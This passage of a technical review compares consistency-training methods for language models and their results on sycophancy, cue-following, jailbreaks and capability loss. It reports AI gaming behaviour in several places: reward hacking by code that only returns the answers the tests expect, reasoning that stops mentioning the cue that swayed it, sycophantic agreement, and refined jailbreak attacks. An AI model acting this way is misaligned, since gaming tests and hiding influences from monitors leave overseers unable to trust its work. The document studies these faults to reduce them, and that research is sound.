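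The formula comes from a simple objective, half the squared gap between the two rates. With *p*_ref held constant, its gradient is

$$\nabla \tfrac{1}{2}(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})^2 = (p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla p_x, \qquad \nabla p_x = \mathbb{E}\big[(T - p_x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big].$$

The value of *r* is the product of these, with the sign reversed because training maximises reward. The formula uses the measured rate in place of the true one, which introduces an error proportional to 1/*N*. Imran and colleagues used 128 samples per prompt, which gives a measured rate of 40% a standard error of about 4 points. With 8 samples, the standard error would be about 17 points, and many of the rewards would reflect chance.

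The RMCT runs optimised the reward with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sample with the others in its group, and added a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the model. Standard GRPO also divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. Every reward for a question is proportional to the gap, so if the runs kept this step, the size of the gap would cancel out within each question and only its direction would matter.

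### Choosing what to match

A trainer can base the target on several prompts instead of a single clean one, by choosing a *reference set* of prompts and a function *Q* that combines their rates. If three versions of a prompt produce a behaviour 40%, 10% and 5% of the time, their mean gives a target of 18% and their minimum gives 5%. The minimum would suit a behaviour that is never wanted, while using the mean doesn't require the trainer to decide which version is right.

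Unlike BCT, this choice allows consistency training without a clean prompt. For example, if a model prefers response A 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, training with both orders in the reference set and the mean as *Q* would pull both rates towards 55%. The trainer would have to extend the reward, which as printed covers only prompts outside the reference set. Imran and colleagues describe this option but tested only the simplest one, with the clean prompt as the sole reference.

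The clean prompt's rate can drift during training because the same weights process both prompts. An optional *anchor reward*, which has the same form as *r* but applies to the reference prompts, counteracts this by pulling each one's rate back to its value before training. Imran and colleagues left it out because they saw little reason for the clean prompt's rate to drift. The cued option in their data was a random wrong answer, and the clean prompt didn't indicate which one.

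### From a yes-or-no behaviour to a distribution

A single rate fully describes a behaviour that either occurs or does not, but an average can hide differences in a graded quantity, such as a quality score or a response's length. Suppose a judge gives every clean response a score of 3 out of 5, while the wrapped responses score 1 in 40% of cases, 3 in 20% and 5 in 40%. Both averages are 3, so a method that matched only averages would not detect the difference.

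In an appendix, Imran and colleagues extend the reward to this case by treating each possible value as its own yes-or-no behaviour and adding up the rewards:

$$r = -\sum_{k} (p_{x,k} - p_{\text{ref},k})(T_k - p_{x,k}),$$

where *T_k* is 1 if the response has value *k*. In the example, a wrapped response that scores 1 or 5 earns −0.24 and one that scores 3 earns +0.96, so training moves the scores towards 3.

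This version ignores the order of the values, and a 4 counts as no closer to 5 than a 1 does. It would also fail for exact token counts, since two long responses rarely have the same length. For continuous quantities, the appendix uses thresholds instead. For each threshold *t*, it compares the share of responses at or below *t* on the two prompts, then adds up the differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(F_x(t) - F_{\text{ref}}(t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

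Here *F_x*(*t*) is the share of wrapped responses with a value of at most *t*, and *F*_ref(*t*) is the same share for the reference. The result depends on how far apart the values are as well as how often they differ. The appendix contains only the derivation, with no experiment on scores or lengths.

### Results on two open-weight models

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT-OSS-20B, which does so by default. They trained with only one cue, the wrong argument from the original BCT experiments, on questions from LogiQA and HellaSwag. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level benchmark, with the trained cue and five held-out ones.

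BCT used 2,048 wrapped prompts and 2,048 ordinary instruction examples. In preliminary runs, it needed at least 2,000 examples to have a clear effect. RMCT used only 64 questions, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 samples. RMCT is therefore the better choice when suitable questions are scarce, while BCT is better when computing time is limited.

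The main measure was how often adding the cue switched the model's answer to the cued option. A second measure was how often the response mentioned the cue when the answer switched this way. A drop in the second measure would indicate obfuscation. The table gives the direction of each change from the untrained model, averaged over three learning rates.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, RMCT |
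|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Lower | Lower, by less | Lower | Lower, by less |
| Switches, held-out average | Lower | Lower, about equally | No clear change | Lower |
| Mentions, trained cue | Lower | No clear drop | Lower | Lower |
| Mentions, held-out average | Lower | No clear drop | Lower | Higher |

BCT did better on the cue used in training. Its weak held-out result on GPT-OSS came mostly from the post hoc cue, which inserts a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply. This cue influenced the model more after BCT than before, and it was the only cue in the test that spanned several turns of conversation.

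The drop in cue mentions after BCT supports the objection to it. As a control, Imran and colleagues trained with two copies of the clean prompt and no cue. Mentions stayed near their original level in the control for BCT, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the drop. When they trained on two kinds of cue instead of one, BCT again cut mentions substantially, while RMCT cut them much less.

Chance complicates both measures, because each test question got only one response per prompt. A model that picks the cued option 20% of the time with or without the cue will appear to switch to it on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this for switches. Chance switches also affect the measure of mentions, because a response is unlikely to mention a cue that did not influence it. If training removes the switches caused by the cue and leaves the chance ones, the share of switches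 with a mention will drop even if the model hides nothing. This could explain part of BCT's result on Llama, but it explains less of the result on GPT-OSS, where BCT reduced mentions on held-out cues without reducing switches.

The test questions were also far too hard for these models. On clean prompts, Llama got 13% right before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT. GPT-OSS got 11%, 14% and 10%. None of these differences is reliable. A model that would probably get a question wrong anyway loses less accuracy by following a cue, so the results may not carry over to questions the model can answer. Imran and colleagues think BCT reduced the cues' influence less here than in the original experiments because the test questions were so much harder than the training questions.

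### How rate matching can still reduce mentions

RMCT reduced mentions in one case, on GPT-OSS with the trained cue. Its reward contains no term for mentions, but it can still discourage them if they tend to occur in responses that follow the cue.

Suppose we sample 100 responses from the earlier model, which picks the cued option 40% of the time. Of the 40 responses that follow the cue, 30 mention it, but only 10 of the other 60 do. The 40 responses that mention the cue then earn −0.12 on average, while the 60 that do not mention it earn +0.08. Training will make mentions rarer, even though that is not its goal. If the cue were mentioned in half of the responses that follow it and half of those that do not, both averages would be zero and training would not push against mentions.

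Imran and colleagues say that, in general, RMCT can cause obfuscation when this kind of correlation is present, and they recommend choosing behaviours that concern the outcome, not the reasoning. They also cite a 2025 finding by Drori and colleagues that training on outputs alone can still make a chain of thought look safer than it is. A trainer could add a separate reward for mentioning the cue, but Imran and colleagues did not test one.

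Their broad definition of a mention includes any text that would make no sense without the cue, even an indirect reference that a reader unaware of the cue might miss. Real monitoring would probably detect mentions at lower rates than these, both before and after training.

### Matching rates without answering well

Gupta and colleagues later compared RMCT with BCT, ACT and AttCT on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. RMCT reduced the influence of held-out cues the most on both models, but it also reduced the influence of cues that pointed to the correct answer. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning, so the test couldn't measure whether they would mention the cues.

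On Gemma, much of RMCT's advantage came from an unwanted tendency to answer D, which the trained model did on 54% of questions without a cue. The reward permits this because a model that always answers D would pick the cued option equally often with and without the cue: 100% of the time when the cue points to D, and 0% when it points to another letter. The rates would match perfectly even though the model's answers didn't depend on the questions.

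Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this by giving the original model roughly the same preference for D. Compared with that adjusted model, RMCT's benefit was close to BCT's on Gemma's held-out cues, but was still clearly larger on Llama. The anchor reward might have prevented the preference, because a general preference for D changes the rates on clean prompts, but their paper does not report a run with that reward. They also used the RMCT algorithm without its original training setup, so the preference may not be typical.

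### A teacher that sees the clean prompt

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to BCT. They argue that training on a fixed set of responses makes a model memorise their surface form, so that it generalises poorly and loses other abilities. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), uses two copies of the model. The *student* is given the wrapped prompt and generates a response. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the original model, is given the clean prompt and computes the probability of each token in the student's response. "On-policy" means that the responses come from the current student, so they change during training.

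In the notation of the BCT loss, the penalty on token *t* is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x').$$

Suppose the user has suggested E. The student gives E a probability of 0.6 and D a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives E 0.05 and D 0.9. If the student writes E, the penalty is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. If it writes D, the penalty is ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, which acts as a reward.

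Added up over a response and averaged over the student's samples, the penalty equals

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

BCT minimises the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. Both versions have the same ideal solution, but BCT raises the probability of responses the original model would have written, while OPCT corrects the student's current mistakes by lowering the probability of text the student writes that the original model would not have written.

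### Less sycophancy than with BCT

Han and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 14,222 pairs of prompts based on MMLU questions. In each wrapped prompt, a user suggested a wrong answer. The table gives the biased reasoning rate, in percent, on 2,000 new questions and the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the suggestion.

| Model | Biased reasoning: untrained | BCT | OPCT | Same answer: untrained | BCT | OPCT |
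|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 78.4 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 90.3 |

OPCT removed at least about three-quarters of the effect on every model, and BCT removed between a third and a half. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed. The test used new questions and new wordings of the same kind of cue, so it does not show how OPCT handles other kinds of cue. Every suggestion in training and testing was also wrong, so the models may partly have learned to avoid suggested answers.

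OPCT also used more resources in the comparison. It sampled four responses to each wrapped prompt, while BCT reused one response per clean question. Han and colleagues report spending about $50 on three OPCT runs for sycophancy and $9 on six BCT runs, making OPCT about eleven times as expensive per run. They did not test whether BCT would match OPCT if it used more responses per question.

On jailbreaks, both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The difference appeared when Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each model and let it refine its attempts. According to their appendix, these attacks succeeded on 16.9% of held-out harmful requests for Qwen3-4B after BCT and 12.0% for Qwen3-8B, but on no more than 1.2% after OPCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, none succeeded after either method. (The main text gives lower rates for BCT, about 12% and 4%.)

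### What happened to other abilities

Han and colleagues measured other abilities with GPQA, with the mathematics set MATH-500 and with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or a minimum word count. These are the scores after jailbreak training, in percent:

| Model | Test | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
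| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

After BCT, GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.5% on four-option questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to most of them. The training setup may have contributed to this collapse, along with the method itself. Training made nine passes over only 100 harmful requests, with refusals as targets and a learning rate ten times that of OPCT. Earlier BCT experiments, which usually mixed in ordinary instructions or tuned the settings more carefully, did not cause such a collapse.

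OPCT did much better, but its losses were larger than "minimal" suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on mathematics. All three models lost between 8 and 16 points on IFEval. The IFEval drop is the most worrying for a method that might one day train models to ignore emphasis, because an effort instruction is also a prompt detail that the model has to follow.

Scores fell less after sycophancy training. GPT-OSS-20B lost 15 to 35 points with BCT across the three tests, and stayed within about 7 points of its original scores with OPCT. With either method, training on a narrow set of refusals seems to lower scores more than training on a broad set of questions.

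Han and colleagues also put the extra text in the teacher's prompt instead of the student's. The teacher saw a request together with a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student saw only the request. OPCT taught the student to bring up such facts unprompted, including in areas absent from training. It did better than supervised fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. OPCT needs a prompt that gets the teacher to behave as the trainer wants in either setup.

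### What each method leaves free to vary

RMCT controls the frequency of one behaviour. When that behaviour is choosing the cued option, the reward does not depend on how long the response is, how carefully it reasons, or whether it discusses the cue. Training therefore does not discourage the model from mentioning the cue, but it also did not stop Gemma from drifting towards D.

In principle, OPCT penalizes any departure from the teacher, because it compares the two models at every token. It would penalize a model that always answered D whenever the teacher gave another letter a higher probability. It also penalizes mentions of the cue, because the teacher's prompt omits the user's opinion and the teacher therefore gives very little probability to a phrase such as "the user thinks it's E". If the student starts such a phrase with probability 0.2 and the teacher would do so with probability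 0.001, the penalty is about 5.3, more than twice the penalty for the wrong answer in the earlier example.

OPCT might therefore cause the same obfuscation as BCT, but Han and colleagues did not measure how often their models mentioned the cue. Their examples show that some mentions remain. One wrapped prompt asks GPT-OSS-20B for its "unbiased opinion for why D is the answer". After OPCT, the model notes that the user wants an argument for D, says D is wrong, and answers C.

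The methods would also treat response length differently. OPCT penalises a student that keeps writing where the teacher would have stopped, so it pushes the length towards that of a clean response. This push may be weak for long reasoning. The sycophancy runs used a discount of 0.9 per token, which normally means that a penalty counts at only about 0.5% of its size for a token 50 positions earlier. An early decision to take a longer route would then be penalised little for the extra length. RMCT would put no pressure on length unless the trainer made length the behaviour to match, which would require the untested extension to distributions.

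OPCT needs a prompt that makes the teacher behave correctly, and access to the teacher's token probabilities. RMCT instead needs a reliable classifier and many samples per question, because each response gives only one yes-or-no result. Over a whole run, though, RMCT used fewer samples. It used 16,384 for its 64 questions, while OPCT used about 57,000 for sycophancy, with a much lower limit on their length. Both papers report training GPT-OSS-20B, but on different questions and cues, so their results do not establish which method works better.

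## When consistency training makes a fault worse

All of these methods assume that the reference behaviour is worth copying. Africa and Mani, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already has a fault. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned open-weight models to show one of four faults, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured each fault before and after. Two of the faults usually became rarer, but sycophancy usually did not, and on average it increased. (The ICML 2026 conference lists the study as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.)

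### Four faults and seven methods

The four faults were:

- *Reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect.
- *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad response leads to bad behaviour in general. Here the narrow kind was risky financial advice, and the test asked open questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
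- A *spurious correlation*, in which the model rates restaurant reviews as positive when they mention the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, which the models learned from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors. The user's proposed answer was always right in training and always wrong in the test.

The study covers 108 faulty models, but many are near-copies that differ only in random seed. One hundred come from five base models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five random seeds for each of four faults. The other eight come from two 70-billion-parameter models, with one seed per fault.

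| Method | Prompts | Where the training target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | Clean and wrapped | The model's output on the clean prompt |
| ACT | Clean and wrapped | The model's activations on the clean prompt |
| Self-Confidence | One | The most probable of three sampled responses |
| Diverse-Decoding | One | The best of three responses from different sampling procedures, as ranked by a separate model |
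| Multi-View Consistency | One, in three answer formats | The standard response, if it agrees with at least one other format |
| Self-Refinement | One | The model's revision of its own draft |
| Self-Rewarding | One | One response, with the model's own score for it written in front |

Only BCT and ACT train a model to ignore a cue. The other five fine-tune the model on its own responses after a step meant to select or improve them. Some of these are only loosely consistency methods. Self-Rewarding, for example, samples a single response and doesn't compare it with anything.

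### Which faults fell and which rose

The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. For BCT and ACT, the brackets give the number of runs, out of 20, in which the fault fell.

| Fault | Rate before | Other five methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −48.5 (19) | −55.2 (20) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.5 (19) | −17.2 (19) |
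| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | −13.2 (14) | +9.5 (6) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +10.0 (7) | +18.8 (2) |

Among the other five methods, Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking the most, by 27.7 points on average. Self-Refinement reduced it by 11.6 points, and the remaining three by less than 3 points each. Results varied a lot between runs, so Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often a fault decreased. Across all seven methods and with the 70-billion-parameter models included, emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, the spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%.

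The last figure probably overstates how often sycophancy rose, because it includes runs with no change, such as any in which the model already agreed with every wrong answer and could not get worse. Africa and Mani do not report how many runs had no change.

Consistency training also affected behaviour outside the four faults. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the appendix interprets this as an improvement in safety, but higher scores mean more compliance.)

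### Doubts about the BCT and ACT results

BCT and ACT had the largest effects, and they are the methods that matter most for cue invariance. But the trained models may have been badly damaged. According to one appendix table, they averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, when guessing would get 25%. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. On GPQA, the BCT models averaged 1.5%, so most of their responses probably contained no usable answer. A model that can't write a coherent response can't cheat on a test either, which could explain part of the drop in reward hacking. (The capability figures are unreliable, though. Another table puts the MMLU average for the other five methods at 37.5%.)

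This kind of damage could also distort the sycophancy result, because the judge had to label every response "agreed" or "corrected", even one that did neither.

Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to poor reference responses, because their models were already sycophantic and their responses to clean prompts often were too. The printed example does not fit this explanation well. Its clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, a user thinks the answer is 14 and asks if that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so training the model to copy a correct response to it should make the model less sycophantic.

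The implementation may have contributed. According to the appendix, the method compares the two prompts over their shared ending, but here the prompts end in different words, so there is little to match beyond the chat template. The clean target also seems to come from the model as it trains, while earlier BCT and ACT experiments fixed it in advance. If training damages the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, the target gets worse too.

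The pairs for emergent misalignment have a different problem. Their wrapped prompts add that the user is "willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns", which is a valid reason to give different financial advice. The faulty models had also learned to give risky advice from prompts with this sentence, so their advice without it may have been safer. If so, BCT and ACT reduced the fault because they trained the models to match their safer behavior on prompts without the sentence.

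The BCT and ACT results therefore show what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence that well-tuned BCT or ACT would make a sycophantic model worse.

### Steady faults and variable faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one response to another and strengthens those that stay the same. Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, so how often a fault occurs cannot fully explain why training affected them differently. On Africa and Mani's account, the difference would have to come from how varied the faulty responses are.

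Suppose training keeps the most common response to each prompt. If a model cheats on a coding task 76% of the time, using five tricks about equally often, and solves it honestly the other 24%, each trick appears in only about 15% of responses, so training would keep the honest solution. If a sycophantic model confirms a wrong answer in nearly the same words 78% of the time, training would keep the sycophantic reply.

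None of the seven methods takes a vote like this, however. Self-Confidence and Diverse-Decoding keep the response with the highest score, so their effect depends on how the score is related to the fault. Africa and Mani write this relation as

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{fault} \mid \text{score} = s).$$

They prove that if η never falls as *s* rises, increasing *k*, the number of independent samples from which the best is kept, cannot lower the fault rate. If η never rises as *s* rises, increasing *k* cannot raise the fault rate.

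For example, suppose half of all responses get a high score, and 90% of these are faulty, compared with 60% of the low-scoring ones. The overall fault rate is then 75%. If the highest-scoring of three samples is selected, it comes from the high-scoring group with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so it is faulty 0.875 × 90% + 0.125 × 60%, or about 86%, of the time. If both groups had the same fault rate, selection would not change it.

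In most of the cases they measured, the fault rate varied by less than 10 points between high- and low-scoring responses, so selection should have had little effect. Training also worked without any selection. On Llama 3.1 8B, Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate response and not at all with eight. (This seems to be a relative change, since some reductions in the same set of experiments are larger than the stated starting rate.)

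As a further control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned four of the models on a single response per prompt, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. They conclude that the reductions came mostly from a shift in the training distribution: fine-tuning on a model's own text changes its behaviour regardless of how that text was selected. This weakens the idea that consistency training averages out variable faults, because reward hacking fell even though the training didn't compare or combine samples.

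They attribute the rise in sycophancy to the selection and refinement steps, because sycophancy did not rise in the control. But when they compared runs with the same model and seed, only Multi-View Consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control (p = 0.042, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

### What the tenfold difference measures

The main quantitative evidence that sycophancy varies less than reward hacking is the KL divergence between training targets written by the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct for the same prompts. Africa and Mani found that the divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. They also read the responses and found that the sycophantic ones followed a rigid template of praise, while the reward hacks took many forms.

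This shows that the two models differed more in their reward-hacking responses than in their sycophantic ones, but not how much one model's responses vary between samples, which the explanation depends on. The gap might also come from the tasks, and honest responses might show a similar one, because there are few sensible ways to answer a question about a greatest common divisor and many ways to complete a coding or writing task. Comparing only two faults also cannot establish that variability determines whether a fault rises or falls.

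The pattern is less simple in larger models. At 70 billion parameters, the five methods other than BCT and ACT raised reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points. In the ten runs on emergent misalignment, they lowered it every time, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the fault steadier. This may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the ten runs for each fault started from only two faulty models.

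### Base models and preference-trained models

On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as a chat assistant, the five methods other than BCT and ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. On the Instruct version, which has had that later training, they lowered it by an average of 0.2 points. They reduced reward hacking by similar amounts on both versions, 16.0 points on the base version and 14.9 on the Instruct version.

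The average rise over all five smaller models was only about 4 points, so the three besides these two must have averaged close to zero. Nearly all of the average increase in sycophancy from these five methods came from one base model.

Africa and Mani conclude that preference training protects a model against this effect. They do not give starting rates for individual models, so the Instruct version may instead have been so sycophantic after the deliberate fine-tuning that it had little room to get worse. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. They still consider base models relevant because developers may apply consistency training before preference training.

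### Does filtering the clean responses solve the problem?

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. To guard against this, they limited their jailbreak data to harmful requests that the model refused in clean form. They describe no such filter for their sycophancy data. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) don't describe one either in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, and they present it as an advantage that BCT doesn't need correct answers. Both teams relied on models that usually behaved well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani give this as the reason their sycophancy result differs from Irpan and colleagues' result.

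Filtering works well when the clean response is usually good and a judge can recognise the exceptions. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of faulty responses and accepts 95% of good ones. If 10% of clean responses are faulty, about 1% of the accepted responses will be faulty. If 78% are faulty, as with the sycophantic models, about 27% of the accepted responses will still be faulty.

Refusals are relatively easy to judge. When Irpan and colleagues checked their automated judges on deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with 91% of the judges' decisions on whether a response fulfilled a dangerous request and 79% of those on whether a response refused a harmless one. It would probably be harder to judge whether a response was careful enough.

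Africa and Mani did not test BCT or ACT with filtered data, so their experiments don't show whether filtering would have prevented the rise in sycophancy. They did test selection by general quality, in which a separate reward model chose the best of several responses. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. Selecting the best response is weaker than filtering because it keeps a response to every prompt, even if all the candidates are sycophantic.

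Another option is to find a better reference for the training targets. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, by Gautam and Shah, starts from models trained with *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show an unwanted trait later. The trait can still return when a prompt resembles the altered ones, and the paper reports that BCT reduced this remaining misalignment. The fault in these models depends on the prompt, so a prompt that does not trigger it can supply good targets.

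### When the reference is only mediocre

The same problem arises with graded behaviour such as effort, where the clean response may be neither clearly good nor bad. Suppose a model makes unit errors in 20% of its answers to plain dosage questions but only 10% of its answers to emphatic ones, because emphasis prompts it to check. If 30% of questions are emphatic, its overall error rate is 17%. Training that perfectly matches the emphatic answers to the plain ones raises that rate to 20%. Emphasis was not a valid reason to check, but the check was useful and the model should have made it on every question.

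Filtering is also harder here, because keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without emphasis would leave mostly easy ones and risk teaching the model to answer every emphatic prompt briefly. A trainer could instead keep the hard questions and take the reference responses from a higher effort setting, provided that those responses are better.

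## Do trained models still follow cues that are right?

A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" gives no evidence but may be right. Consistency training could make a model ignore correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and most tests of these methods cannot detect this because they include only wrong suggestions.

Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same questions, then tested them with right and wrong cues. All four methods reduced the influence of right cues about as much as that of wrong cues.

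### One training set, four methods

The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer suggested by a user, and 239 of the suggestions were correct. Gupta and colleagues put every suggestion before the question because ACT's loss covers only the text after the cue. They used the published code for each method, trained every model with three random seeds, and wrote down their predictions before each experiment. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

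The table gives the percentage of questions on which a wrong cue made the model abandon a correct answer for the cued one.

| Model | Cue | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Trained | 49.0 | 11.6 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Five held-out kinds | 54.6 | 42.1 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | 55.5 | 35.0 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 4.2 |
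| Llama 3.1 8B | Five held-out kinds | 42.1 | 42.1 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 18.8 |

BCT left Llama's average rate of following held-out cues unchanged, but the rates for some individual cues changed a lot. After training, Llama followed an inserted earlier reply less often (58.0%, down from 75.1%) and an argument for a wrong option more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%). Arguments also influenced Gemma more after BCT. In the original experiments on GPT-3.5, BCT likewise did little to reduce the influence of wrong arguments.

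Some of BCT's benefit on Gemma did not depend on having cues in the training prompts. A self-training control without suggestions in its prompts reduced following of the trained cue to 23.7%, a drop about two-thirds as large as BCT's. On Llama, the same control raised cue-following to 59.2%.

RMCT had the lowest rates, though on Gemma it also gave the model a preference for the letter D. An exploratory run with the anchor reward avoided this preference. In that run, the most frequent letter made up about 30% of clean answers, and the rate of following held-out cues still fell to about 35%.

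### A rule for selectivity

Gupta and colleagues measure the influence of right and wrong cues separately. *Harmful-cue following* is how often a cue for a wrong option makes the model choose that option, among questions it answers correctly on the clean prompt. *Helpful-cue following* is how often a cue for the correct option makes the model choose that option, among questions it gets wrong on the clean prompt.

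Training produces a drop in each rate, measured on the same questions before and after. Gupta and colleagues count a method as selective if

$$d_{\text{harmful}} \ge 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\text{helpful}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{harmful}}.$$

Suppose training cuts the rate at which a model follows harmful cues from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points. The method is selective if the rate for helpful cues falls from 80% to 70%, but not if it falls to 60%. The first condition excludes methods that barely change anything, because comparing the two drops would mean little for them.

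This test used 400 questions with six wordings of the suggestion, three similar to those in training and three new. Each wording appeared in four positions and named either the correct option or a wrong one. The table gives the drops in percentage points, averaged over wordings and positions.

| Model | Method | Helpful drop | Harmful drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 |
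| Gemma 2 2B | ACT | 30.9 | 25.2 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AttCT | 28.0 | 21.2 | 1.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMCT | 41.6 | 37.7 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | 14.6 | 4.1 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ACT | 24.7 | 18.6 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AttCT | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMCT | 47.3 | 38.0 | 1.24 |

No method comes near the required ratio of 0.5. BCT's 3.55 on Llama looks more extreme than it is, because the ratio divides by the reduction in harmful-cue following, which was very small there.

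A ratio above 1 does not mean that training weakened correct cues more thoroughly than wrong ones. The untrained models followed correct cues more often, so those cues had more influence to lose. Write *H* for helpful-cue following and *W* for harmful-cue following, with 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the trained one. Gupta and colleagues also report the ratio of proportional drops, and dividing one ratio by the other gives the starting difference:

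$$\frac{H_0 - H_1}{W_0 - W_1} \Big/ \frac{1 - H_1/H_0}{1 - W_1/W_0} = \frac{H_0}{W_0}.$$

This comes to about 1.25 on Gemma and 1.5 on Llama. A method that weakened every cue by the same fraction would have those ratios. The results on Gemma are close to 1.25, so correct and wrong cues lost almost the same fraction of their influence. On Llama, leaving BCT aside, correct cues kept slightly more of their influence than wrong ones did.

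### Right and wrong suggestions on the same question

One rate is measured on questions the model already answers correctly, and the other on questions it gets wrong. A model is probably easier to sway when it has no firm answer, so differences in the questions, as well as in the cues, could affect the comparison.

Gupta and colleagues therefore ran another test on questions that both the untrained and the trained model answered wrongly on the clean prompt. They presented each question once with a cue for the correct option and once with a cue for a wrong option that neither model had chosen. Both cues came before the answer options. With BCT, the rate at which Gemma followed the correct cue fell from 62% to 6%, and the rate at which it followed the wrong cue fell from 57% to 5%. Across all methods and both models, the drop for the correct cue was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger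 than the drop for the wrong cue. Only AttCT on Llama had a reliably larger drop for the correct cue.

Gemma trained with RMCT is a partial exception. After training, it followed correct cues on 11% of these questions, down from 61%, and wrong cues on 4%. The remaining influence was small but favoured correct cues more than before.

The untrained models barely distinguished correct cues from wrong ones on these questions either, following the correct ones 58% to 66% of the time and the wrong ones 56% to 59%. A bare suggestion gives no sign of whether it is right, and the models' own answers were wrong. Training therefore removed a tendency to follow suggestions on questions the models otherwise got wrong, rather than an ability to recognise good suggestions, which they barely had.

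That willingness can be useful if users are usually right. A model that kept its answer when its confidence was high and deferred when it was low would pass the selectivity rule without evaluating the suggestion itself. It would resist wrong cues on questions it could already answer and accept correct cues on the rest. None of the four methods produced this simpler form of selectivity either.

### Why ignoring the cue minimises the loss

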